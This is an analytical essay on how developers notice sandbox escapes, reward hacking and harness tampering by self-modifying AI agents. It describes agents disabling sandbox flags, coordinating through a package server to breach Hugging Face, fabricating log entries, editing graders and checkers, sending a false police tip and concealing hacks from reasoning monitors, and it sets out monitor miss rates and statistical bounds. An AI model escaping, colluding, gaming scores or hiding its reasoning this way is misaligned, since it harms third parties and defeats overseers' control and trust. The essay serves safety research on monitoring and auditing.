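A sandbox can stop an escape without anyone learning that an agent tried. If a firewall drops an agent's request for a forbidden website, the agent gets an error message and carries on. Nothing has leaked, but the agent or one of its descendants may look for another way out, and a developer who doesn't know about the failed attempt has no reason to prepare for the next one. An agent can also get out through a service that the sandbox has to allow, and go unnoticed because nobody reads the log that recorded the whole escape.

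### What does noticing require?

A developer needs four things to notice an escape while it is happening:

- Logs of network connections and file access, which a system outside the sandbox writes and stores where the agent can't change them.
- A way to link each log entry to a particular agent. If many agents share one password, a server's log may show that someone used the password but not which agent it was.
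- Automatic alerts for events such as a refused connection or an unexpected administrator account.
- A person who reads the alerts, understands them and has the authority to stop the run.

Even a developer with all four may miss an agent that misuses an action it has permission to take. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) distinguishes a sandbox failure from a permission failure. An agent that deletes important files in its own workspace has not escaped, so a log of blocked connections would contain nothing unusual. An approval rule cannot contain a program that has already escaped the sandbox.

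The developers of self-modifying systems report few of these measures. The best-protected record is the command log kept by the Infinity Machine's kernel. That log is still incomplete because the command that starts a script doesn't show every address the script contacts. In DGM and Hyperagents, the agents can rewrite some of the logging code.

The safety sections of the DGM, Hyperagents and Infinity Machine papers don't describe a log of network connections or an alert for attempted escapes. The DGM researchers monitor performance and code changes, which might not reveal an escape. The closest thing to an alert is SICA's overseer, which can cancel an agent's run, but the agent can edit the overseer.

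### Programs that loosened their own limits

The clearest count of such behaviour comes from *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), in which Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program for improving other programs. The code included a flag that made generated programs run in a sandbox. The researchers generated 10,000 rewrites in each condition and counted how many disabled the flag.

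GPT-4 disabled the sandbox in 0.4% to 0.5% of its rewrites, and GPT-3.5 in 0.1% to 0.2%. Adding a warning about the risk made little difference. Both models are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. But even rare edits add up over a long search. At GPT-4's rate, an AlphaEvolve search of 100,000 programs would contain more than 400 of them.

The researchers could count these edits because the flag was in the code that the model rewrote. Putting the flag there was also the design's weakness, because a program should not be able to turn off its own sandbox. The same edit would have no effect in a system that starts the container from outside the program. The count also doesn't show why the model made the edits. It could have dropped the flag while simplifying the code, without trying to escape.

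*The AI Scientist* (Lu et al., 2024) describes more disruptive behaviour by a system from Sakana AI and academic partners that plans machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. In one run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until a person had to intervene. In another, it saved nearly a terabyte of model copies. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

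None of this was strictly a sandbox escape, because the system had very little sandboxing. Lu and colleagues recommended containers, restricted internet access and storage limits for anyone running it. The runaway processes and the full disk were easy to notice because they used up the machine's resources. A single extra process that used little memory could have run for much longer before anyone noticed it.

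For the Infinity Machine, Ganesan reports seeing no attempt to escape a sandbox or read hidden data. But unlike the STOP researchers, Ganesan did not systematically search the agents' records for such attempts, and describes the result as "an absence of observed incidents, not a measured rate". The search would have been manageable, because there were few runs and the kernel had already logged their commands.

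### How OpenAI learned that its agents had escaped

The best-documented escape involved agents that were not modifying themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards so that the results would reflect their full ability.

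Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the others. But they could all download software packages from an internal server that had internet access. The agents began leaving each other messages on that server, then exploited flaws in it to get online. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

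Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

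OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff had several chances to notice what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or tools detected | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no immediate response |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and its message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
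| July 5 | The package server had failed under heavy use by agents, and responders found an unauthorised account on it | OpenAI took the server offline, brought up a rebuilt version with fixes and resumed the evaluations on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had breached its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server | OpenAI investigated and connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach the next day |

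Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server early on July 8, about a day after the evaluations resumed. OpenAI's next alert came eleven and a half days later. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion, responded to it and announced it, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

The alert on July 19 was about agents that had started attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI describes this attack as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys that the agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and that the address of OpenAI's package server had appeared in its own investigation. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken longer to link them to the breach.

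In June, OpenAI had most of what a developer needs to notice an escape. A tool raised an alert, and responders correctly traced it to the evaluation and found the message board. But they let the run continue, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn of the board or understand its importance. The fixes in early July therefore closed the routes agents had used but did not address the agents' cooperation, and agents soon found another route.

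An alert also has to lead to action quickly. On July 19, agents were still able to create an administrator account almost five hours after the alert. In between, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with its own monitoring, which is a good reason to keep them out of the monitored environment.

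Records can also mislead investigators. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although OpenAI says the logs that its graders and monitors read were unaffected.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions, which had focused on internal coding use, to training and evaluation runs. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

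OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI knew what it was looking for when it made that assessment. An earlier alert alone would not have been enough, because staff received one on June 27 and let the run continue. The rule that staff must pause uncertain cases is probably the more important change.

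The company is also adding tripwires and automated tests of its controls. A small developer could do something similar by having a harmless script request a forbidden address from inside an agent's container. If nobody receives an alert, the developer has found a gap in its monitoring.

### What carries over to self-modifying agents?

OpenAI's agents differed from DGM's in ways that made an escape more likely. They were much more capable, their task was to exploit software, and tens of thousands of them ran on shared infrastructure. A DGM agent fixing a bug in a Python project has less reason to attack a server. The incident therefore can't show how often self-modifying systems would escape, but several of its causes could also arise in them.

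One cause of the sandbox escape was the agents' attempt to cheat on an evaluation. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI says they were looking for solutions.

Faulty tasks increased the incentive to cheat. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and some of them may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board. If a self-modifying system keeps testing agents on an impossible task, they similarly gain nothing from working on it honestly. Removing such tasks would reduce the incentive to cheat and make the scores more accurate.

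Other sandboxes could have the same way out. Hyperagents gives its agents a package mirror, the same kind of service that OpenAI's agents exploited. This mirror may be much better protected, but a developer who blocks ordinary internet traffic still has to monitor any service that fetches files for an agent.

What agents inherit may matter most in a system with an archive. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. On July 19, agents running on a different model also regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left on the package server.

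In DGM, later agents could inherit code for escaping the sandbox without any retraining. Deleting the container where the escape happened would not remove that code from the archive, or anything the agent had stored on another machine. So after an escape, a developer has to search the archive and every service the agents could reach.

### Some cases came to light months later

Anthropic's experience shows that an incident can be hard to find after the run has finished. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

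Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. An AI agent helped choose the transcripts but missed a set from other runs that had also been online. Staff came across that set in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

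The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity. The wider search provides much stronger evidence than the first search, although both depended on what the transcripts contained. A network log for each container would have shown more directly which runs had been online.

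Self-modifying systems produce far fewer transcripts, so a model could read every log from a run like DGM's. Developers who report no escapes could reasonably do this before publishing.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access while a task is running. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent evaluations of unreleased models run inside its sandbox tools. It found models using configuration mistakes, but none breaking through the sandbox to reach outside systems. This supports the view that developers should test their settings at least as carefully as the sandbox software.

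Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a further review published on October 9, describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around restrictions on data, and avoiding limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents.

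One incident took months to become public. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police an invented tip. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

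The model's task required access to live websites, so it had not escaped from anything. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A network log would have shown a visit to an ordinary public website. To notice the problem, a person or program would have had to read what the model sent. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

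The Infinity Machine's autonomous mode, which gives two agents internet access, has a similar gap. Ganesan writes that agents cannot publish anything, but an agent with a shell and an unrestricted connection can submit a form. In the safety section, Ganesan doesn't mention a filter that would prevent this. Developers can avoid the risk by giving such agents a tool that only retrieves pages and by logging every request.

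### An agent that replaced its own model

In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), the security company Irregular tested a different way for an agent to exceed its task. The same model ran both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain requests into an invented database language, and at first got none of the held-out test queries right.

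The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries properly. They gave it access to the application's code, the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new version, but did not mention training. The agent identified the model as the source of the problem, retrained it and deployed the new version, which then powered both the application and any new instance of the agent.

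Agents proposed retraining more often when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less often when the application had an obvious fix. They were less reliable at completing retraining than at proposing it. In further experiments, a retrained model memorised sensitive information and could later repeat it without access to the source. Retraining also removed a refusal the model had learned.

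Irregular's researchers were looking for this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how long it would go unnoticed in ordinary use. An operator could easily miss it, because the agent used only permitted tools and the visible result was better answers from the application, which the operator had asked for.

Most of the self-modifying systems described here call models on a provider's servers, so their agents cannot retrain those models in place. An agent could change the model if the developer hosted it locally and let the agent write to the model's files. The developer might then credit the scaffold for a rise in the benchmark score that came from the changed model. Making the weights read-only would prevent the change, and comparing a fingerprint of the weights before and after each run would reveal it.

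An agent can also loosen its limits over several generations. Gertler and colleagues imagine one that first edits a test to accept incomplete work, then lets a new tool write files, and then disables the approval step for that tool. In a DGM-style archive, three agents in the same lineage could make those edits. A reviewer who compared each agent only with its parent might accept all three edits, so the reviewer should also compare the latest agent's tests and permissions with those of the first.

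## How much does a report of no incidents prove?

In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues report that they found "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" in the agents the system generated. That statement would also be true if nobody had checked, so how much it proves depends on what they looked for, how many agents they checked, and how often their checks would have caught a problem.

The paper says that the researchers monitored performance and code changes, but it doesn't list the behaviours they searched for or say who read the logs. The researchers go further in an appendix, writing that they are "confident the work we have done was never unsafe". Finding no incidents supports that claim only if they searched thoroughly.

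The phrase "harmful or malicious" is also narrow. It evidently doesn't include gaming a score, since the same paper describes agent 114 getting around the hallucination checker. "Malicious" also implies intent, which a reviewer can't determine from a diff. In its *Background* to a review of cheating in AI evaluations, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoids this problem by counting a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. A reviewer can apply that test to a log by checking, for example, whether the agent opened the answer file.

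Ganesan is more careful about the Infinity Machine, reporting that no escape attempts were observed without presenting this as a measured rate. Measuring a rate requires a known number of cases and a search that would probably have found the behaviour if it had occurred.

### What a clean audit can rule out

Suppose a reviewer audits $n$ agents perfectly, and each has the same independent chance $p$ of misbehaving. The chance of finding nothing is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

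$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For the 80 agents in DGM's main run, the bound is about 3.7%. Even if a perfect audit of the whole run found no incidents, the underlying rate of misbehavior could still be one agent in 30.

A run of this size would probably miss rare behaviour. In the STOP experiments, GPT-4 disabled the sandbox flag in up to 0.5% of its rewrites. At that rate, 80 rewrites have a 67% chance of containing no such edit. A developer would need about 600 clean cases to show that the rate was below 0.5%.

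Real audits also miss things. If the reviewer catches a fraction $s$ of violations, the chance of detecting one in any given agent falls from $p$ to $sp$, and the bound becomes

$$p_{\max}=\frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{s}\approx\frac{3}{sn}$$

An audit that catches half of all violations therefore gives a bound of about 7.4% for 80 agents. If the reviewer reads only a random sample of 20 and catches half of the violations in it, the bound rises to about 28%.

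Without an audit, $s$ is zero and there is no bound. Nobody systematically searched the Infinity Machine's 104 recorded runs for escape attempts, so the number of runs puts no bound on the rate. A perfect audit could have shown that fewer than about 2.8% of them contained an attempt.

### Why related agents count for less

The calculation treats each agent as a separate piece of evidence, but DGM's agents inherit most of their code from earlier agents. If one agent makes a bad edit early in the run and 40 others descend from it, an audit may find 40 affected agents even though the edit happened only once. Without that edit, the audit might have found none.

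In an extreme case, the 80 agents might form eight families of ten, with every member of a family behaving the same way. The audit would provide only eight independent observations, and the bound would rise from 3.7% to 31%. The correct bound for DGM is probably between the two, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how closely the behavior of related agents matches. In addition, about half of DGM's child agents could no longer edit code and attempted at most ten tasks, so they had fewer chances to misbehave.

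Counting task attempts instead of agents doesn't solve the problem. DGM's roughly 2,850 attempts would give a bound of about 0.1%, but the attempts are even less independent than the agents, because each agent used the same code for all its attempts.

Someone planning to run DGM again may care more about how often a whole run contains an incident. One clean run is a single observation, so the upper bound on that rate is 95%.

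### How often do automated checks catch cheating?

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three of the checks that developers use: held-out tests, a model acting as judge, and a check for changes to the test files. The researchers gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems. Each agent worked in a folder that held the visible tests and the script that ran them, and could edit both. People reviewed the submissions that any of the checks flagged.

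The published tables imply that the three agents cheated in 14 submissions, mostly by writing expected answers into their code. Comparing results on the visible and held-out tests caught seven of these submissions. It missed four that passed every test and three that failed even the visible tests. It also flagged seven submissions that were not cheating by this definition, such as correct programs that ran too slowly.

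The judges did better. One judge, GPT-5, read the problem and the final code for 308 submissions from two of the agents. It missed two of the 12 cases that the paper counts as cheating, or about 17%, and raised three false alarms. In both missed cases, one of the tests was wrong and the agent had written code to match it. The judge had not seen the tests, so the code looked like an honest mistake. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR measured the same 17% miss rate on its own, more complex tasks.

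These detection rates may be too high, because people only spot-checked the submissions that no method had flagged. The count leaves out any cheating that every method missed.

The check for changed files found one agent that had edited the test script and five cases of an agent deleting it after passing the tests. One edit is too few to estimate a detection rate. Such a check should reliably detect changes to the files it covers, but it would not have detected what DGM's agent 114 did, because that agent changed only its own logging code.

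A self-modifying agent leaves long logs of commands and results, unlike the short solutions written for programming contests. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, most of them lightweight, as judges of cheating on 5,021 examples from several public datasets. The best model gave a random case of cheating a higher suspicion score than a random honest case about 96% of the time. But the share of cheating that four of the strongest judges caught was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two datasets in which agents used tools over many steps than on the others.

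Those two datasets differ from the rest in several ways, so tool use may not explain the whole drop. The study also left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens. One Infinity Machine run used 2.1 million tokens, so the judges' results in the study may not apply to logs that long.

The contents of the log also matter. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.4 could detect agents exploiting flaws in command-line tasks. GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the exploits when it could read the agents' reasoning, but only 44% when it saw just their commands and the results. In both cases, the researchers set the detection threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. A developer who saves only commands and results may therefore lose almost half of the review's ability to detect cheating.

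The table shows what each detection rate would imply if a developer checked 80 independent agents and found nothing.

| Check | What it examines | Violations caught | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect audit | Everything relevant | 100% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5 as judge, Gabor and colleagues | Problem and final code | 83% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, *Terminal Wrench* | Commands, results and reasoning | 82% | 4.5% |
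| Held-out tests, Gabor and colleagues | Test results | 50% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, *Terminal Wrench* | Commands and results | 44% | 8.4% |
| No audit | Nothing | 0% | None |

These figures are optimistic for a system like DGM because its agents are related and a judge may do worse on violations unlike those in the experiments.

### What the US government found in its old transcripts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, searched for cheating in transcripts it had collected for other purposes. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the method. Three models read each transcript, along with the intended solution and examples of known ways to cheat. They rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and the published results count detections with an average rating of at least 5.

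Some of the transcripts came from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that DGM used. In five of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed the tests with code that did not properly fix the problem. In one of those five, it disabled the check that was failing. In two tasks, OpenAI's o3 looked up newer versions of the software and copied other people's fixes. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 found answers online in three cases and o3 in one.

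If DGM's agents had passed tests this way as often as o4-mini did, they would have done so in about 28 attempts. DGM used a different model, so the real number could be much lower or zero. The DGM paper doesn't report a count, and its statement about "harmful or malicious" behaviour may not cover such cases.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. For example, o4-mini edited test files in eight SWE-bench tasks, but the edits had no effect because CAISI's system restores the original files before grading. Someone who investigated only suspiciously high scores would not have found those edits.

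People at CAISI checked every successful case that CAISI reported, which should have removed most false alarms. But CAISI did not publish a detection rate, and it warns that its tool may have missed cases. Its reports of zero cases therefore have the same limitation as DGM's statement, although CAISI does describe its search. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also recommends reviewing transcripts to find faulty tools and tasks.

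### Planting known violations

A developer can measure how often reviewers detect violations by planting some for them to find. The developer copies real agent versions and adds a harmless violation to some of the copies, such as code that opens a decoy answer file or drops failures from a log. The reviewers then examine all the copies without knowing which were altered. The altered copies have to stay out of the archive, or later agents could inherit the planted code.

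A small number of planted cases leaves the reviewers' detection rate uncertain. If they catch 17 of 20, the best estimate is 85%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 62%. At 62%, a clean review of 80 independent agents gives an upper bound of about 5.9% on the incident rate.

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, did this with recorded code changes from DGM, Hyperagents and AFlow, a system that searches for better agent workflows. GPT 5.6 Sol wrote pairs of edits for the same place in the code. One edit in each pair broke a rule, for instance by overwriting a computed accuracy with 1.0 before saving it, while the other served a similar purpose legitimately. Because GPT wrote both, it is harder for a reviewer to identify the rule-breaking edit by recognising GPT's coding style.

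The researchers then asked eight models to pick out the bad edits from the rest of a change. GPT 5.6 Sol found 86.7% of them and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the planted legitimate edits. The much cheaper GPT 5.6 Luna found 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3%. Gemini 3.7 Flash found only 24.8%. A small model the researchers had trained for the task found 83.4%, but it also flagged 81.2% of the legitimate edits, so its flags did little to distinguish bad edits from legitimate ones.

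Most models did better when the researchers pointed to specific lines and asked whether those lines were tampering. Claude Opus 5, for example, answered correctly 90.4% of the time. A reviewer may therefore recognise a bad edit when asked about it directly but miss it in a long diff. The planted edits also followed patterns the researchers already knew, so reviewers might catch fewer violations of a new kind.

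Wang and colleagues next used Luna to review the real changes that several developers had published. Luna flagged something in 63.1% of DGM's iterations and 73.6% of Hyperagents'. The final best agents carried an average of 3.5 flagged edits in DGM and 5.2 in Hyperagents. Some of these edits had entered the lineage in the first ten iterations and remained until the end. Because agents inherit edits in this way, they are poor independent evidence.

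These results do not show that most DGM iterations involved misconduct. The study defines tampering without regard to intent or whether the edit raised a score, so a careless change that leaves a record incomplete can count. People also checked only a sample of Luna's findings. If Luna wrongly flags 6.3% of legitimate edits, a change containing ten such edits has about a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. The planted legitimate edits were designed to resemble tampering, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms.

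The findings are still worth following up. About 30% of those in DGM concerned code that keeps records, and 59% of those in Hyperagents concerned code that evaluates results. The Hyperagents findings may include both score-tracking tools that the agents built for themselves and attempts to affect the official score. Someone would have to read the flagged lines to find out.

Neither the DGM paper nor the Infinity Machine paper reports planting violations to see whether a review of the agents' behaviour would catch them. Ganesan did test scoring programs with fake planets and invalid solutions, but this checks whether a scorer accepts a bad answer, not whether someone reading the logs would notice an agent looking for hidden data. Roesner and Kohno's attack served as an outside test of review for SICA, whose committee of judges approved the insecure changes.

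### What can outsiders check?

When developers publish their records, other people can search them again with better tools or a different definition of misconduct. Zhang and colleagues promised to release all of DGM's code and full agent logs, the complete lineage with its diffs, prompts and settings, and the evaluation code.

Much of this is available. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) used logs from six DGM runs, which covered the full system and two control versions on each of two benchmarks. Outsiders could recover each agent's parent, the change o1 proposed and the result of each task. One control run on Polyglot was incomplete, with records of only 20 attempts.

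None of the six is the hallucination experiment, so outsiders can't use these logs to count how often agents removed the markers.

Publication has already proved useful. Outsiders found the answer leak in DGM's code, and Wang and colleagues could trace suspected tampering through DGM's record of which version came from which. They could not do this for ADAS, an earlier system in which a fixed agent designs new ones, because its published files don't include such a record.

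Anyone can use the Infinity Machine's published files to verify its discoveries. But an outsider would need the kernel's record of the agents' commands to search for escape attempts, and the paper does not list that record among the published files.

Ganesan also has not yet released the files from the three autonomous runs. The files include the invalid solutions that agents used to test the scoring programs. Until they are public, outsiders can't judge whether the 18 to 24 attempts in each audit were difficult or easy tests.

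### Reporting standards leave out the search

Shah and Kathrotia, in their November 2026 framework, propose three standards for reporting on self-improving scaffolds:

- Use separate tasks for the search, for validation and for the final test.
- Report the cost of the search separately from the cost of running the finished agent.
- Test the result with at least two models, and switch off the evolved parts one at a time to see whether each one helps.

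These standards help readers judge whether an improvement is real. The DGM researchers did some of what the standards require, including testing their best agent on another benchmark and with other models. But a developer could meet all three without reporting how many incidents occurred, how many logs anyone reviewed or how often the review would catch a violation.

The framework also sets four safety boundaries: read-only grading code and protected logs, no way for an agent to expand its own permissions, safeguards for stored memory, and tests of the scaffold's code. These boundaries cover how to build the system, but don't require evidence that the protections worked during a run.

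Shah and Kathrotia list warning signs that include commands that read a project's git history, a large gap between visible and hidden scores, unexpected changes to protected files, and sudden rises in token use. A developer could search every log for these signs, plant examples to measure the detection rate, and publish the number of logs searched and cases found, including failed attempts. Even if the search found nothing, readers could calculate how common the behaviour might still be.

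## Do the safeguards suppress the behaviour researchers want to study?

Developers who use self-modifying agents to get better software want them never to cheat, but researchers who study how cheating develops over generations need some agents to cheat, and need a record of what they did before and afterwards. DGM's creators wanted agents that faked fewer tool calls, but they also published agent 114's removal of the markers as a case study. Moving the log out of the agents' reach would have made the score more trustworthy but prevented the case study.

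Developers also benefit from seeing misbehaviour, because a safeguard designed only for known tricks may fail against new ones. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, argue that new ones are unavoidable in open-ended AI, meaning systems that keep producing things that are both novel and possible for an observer to learn from. Let $e_t(s)$ be the average error that an observer who stopped watching at time $t$ would make in predicting the output from time $s$. Under their definition of novelty, for every later time $u$ there is an even later time $v$ whose output that observer would predict less well:

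$$e_t(v)>e_t(u)$$

Someone who writes a list of forbidden behaviours at time $t$ and never updates it has the same problem as that observer. DGM may not meet the definition, because it ran for 80 iterations on a fixed benchmark, but its agents found a trick that its creators had tried to prevent.

Sheth and colleagues conclude, from reasoning and examples rather than an experiment, that an open-ended system can't be fast, novel and safe all at once. They would slow the system down for drug discovery and accept more risk for games or art. The trade-off should be milder inside a good sandbox, where a surprising program can do little harm, so how much a safeguard limits novelty depends largely on how it works.

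### Four ways to act on behaviour

A safeguard can affect misbehaviour in four ways:

- **Block the consequences.** The agent can try to contact a website, but the container has no network connection.
- **Remove opportunities.** The developer hides the checking code, limits which files the agent may edit, or ends the run early.
- **Discourage attempts.** The developer tells the agent not to do something, or penalises it for doing so.
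- **Exclude offenders.** The system refuses to use a flagged version as a parent.

Some safeguards have more than one effect. Turning off the network, for example, stops an agent from leaking data but also removes its opportunity to look up answers.

### Blocked attempts can still leave evidence

Safeguards that block the consequences of an action seem to interfere least with observing it. Ganesan turned off network access by default for the agents that searched for solutions, and those agents still gamed scorers four times. CAISI's reviewers could count o4-mini's edits to test files even though the edits had no effect on grading.

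In an evolving population, however, blocking an attempt to fake a score also removes the reward for it. In DGM, a faked score can make an agent many times as likely to become a parent as an agent with an honest score, but a grader that agents can't tamper with removes that advantage. A researcher could still measure how often agents try to fake a score, but not how quickly successful faking would spread.

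Blocking a connection also prevents researchers from seeing what an agent would have done with a reply. The log records only that the agent requested a website and got an error. Researchers could put an imitation website inside the sandbox to answer the request, then record what the agent does next. To study how score-faking spreads, they could similarly let agents exploit a flawed public score while a second program, which the agents can't access, calculates the true one. They would have to select parents using the flawed score, so the resulting agents would be unsuitable for ordinary use.

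### What happens when agents can read the checker?

In DGM's hallucination experiment, Zhang and colleagues saw more objective hacking when the agents could read the functions that checked for faked tool calls. They don't report how many runs they compared or how many agents hacked the score in each condition, so the size of the increase is unclear.

The difference could have several causes. Agents that can read the checker may attempt hacks more often because its code shows exactly what earns points. Or agents may try just as often when the checker is hidden, but fail more because they have to guess how it works. Part of the difference might also come from reviewers, since an edit that names a checking function is easier to recognise as a hack.

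A developer may not care which explanation is right, because hiding the checker reduces successful hacks under either of the first two. But the difference matters a great deal to a researcher studying the hacking itself. If agents try just as often, the failed attempts should still be in the logs, and the researcher loses little. If agents stop trying, there may be no attempts to study.

In Ganesan's system, the public part of each task includes a local verifier, a program that agents can read and use to check their own work. Ganesan considers the agents "strong enough to game any scorer they can read". The four incidents are consistent with that view, but Ganesan did not repeat the tasks with the verifier hidden. Hiding it would also have made honest work harder, because an agent looking for a better quantum circuit needs to know whether each candidate is valid. Hiding makes more sense for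 a scorer that only approximates the goal, since an exact verifier with no loophole can safely stay visible.

Limiting what an agent may edit can completely remove an opportunity to cheat, but only if the limit covers the right code. DGM's agents could change only their own code, but that code wrote the log the checker read. Barring them from editing the logging code would have prevented agent 114's trick. The researchers would then have known that the log was secure, but not that an agent would disobey an instruction to leave the markers alone.

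Ending a run early is a weak defence against simple tricks. Agent 114 needed two modifications, and Ganesan's agents usually found a loophole within one iteration. Other behaviour takes longer to appear. When Roesner and Kohno tried to teach DGM insecure habits through a malicious benchmark, the early proposals tended to be general workflow tools. They allowed 12 generations, more than enough for benchmark-specific tools to emerge. Someone who stopped after three might have seen every quick way of faking a score but missed a habit that takes several edits to develop.

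### An instruction that kept a behaviour out of sight

DGM's diagnosis prompt tells the model to focus on an agent's "general coding abilities" rather than fixes for particular issues. In public comments that Roesner and Kohno quote, DGM's creators say they wrote the prompt partly to prevent over-specialisation. An agent that memorised 60 benchmark tasks would get a high score but be of little use for anything else.

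Roesner and Kohno discovered what this instruction was suppressing because it interfered with their attack. In their malicious benchmark, agents had to write programs that fetch web pages securely. Such a program normally checks a server's certificate to confirm it has reached the right server. Every test server presented an invalid certificate, so an agent could pass the benchmark only by turning the check off. An otherwise identical clean benchmark used valid certificates.

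For the attack to work, DGM had to turn this trick into a reusable tool, and an evolved agent had to use the tool on ordinary websites. DGM produced no such tools in the preliminary experiments, so the researchers changed the diagnosis prompt to encourage tools that supply reusable code. In a run with the changed prompt and the model Qwen3.5-397B, DGM wrote a tool called `https_fetch_scaffold`, which always turned off the certificate check. When the researchers later asked the evolved agent to fetch a page from an ordinary public website, it used the tool and wrote insecure code.

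This is good news for developers, because one instruction apparently made the attack much harder. But someone who tested only the standard system could have wrongly concluded that DGM's agents can't pick up insecure habits from their benchmarks. The size of the effect is unknown, because Roesner and Kohno give no rates for the original prompt and also replaced the models that DGM normally uses. Their attacks on SICA and Hyperagents succeeded without a comparable change, so the weakness isn't limited to the altered DGM.

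Instructions often fail. Agent 114 removed the markers after researchers told it not to, and in the STOP experiments of 2023, a warning about the risk hardly changed how often models disabled the sandbox flag. An instruction that agents sometimes ignore is less of a problem for researchers studying this behaviour, because violations still occur and the instruction makes them easier to identify.

### When a penalty teaches silence

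A penalty can reduce the evidence of misbehaviour without reducing the misbehaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how this happened at Google when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. This happened during ordinary training, which changes the model itself, and didn't involve an evolving archive of agents, so it is only indirect evidence about systems like DGM.

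*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

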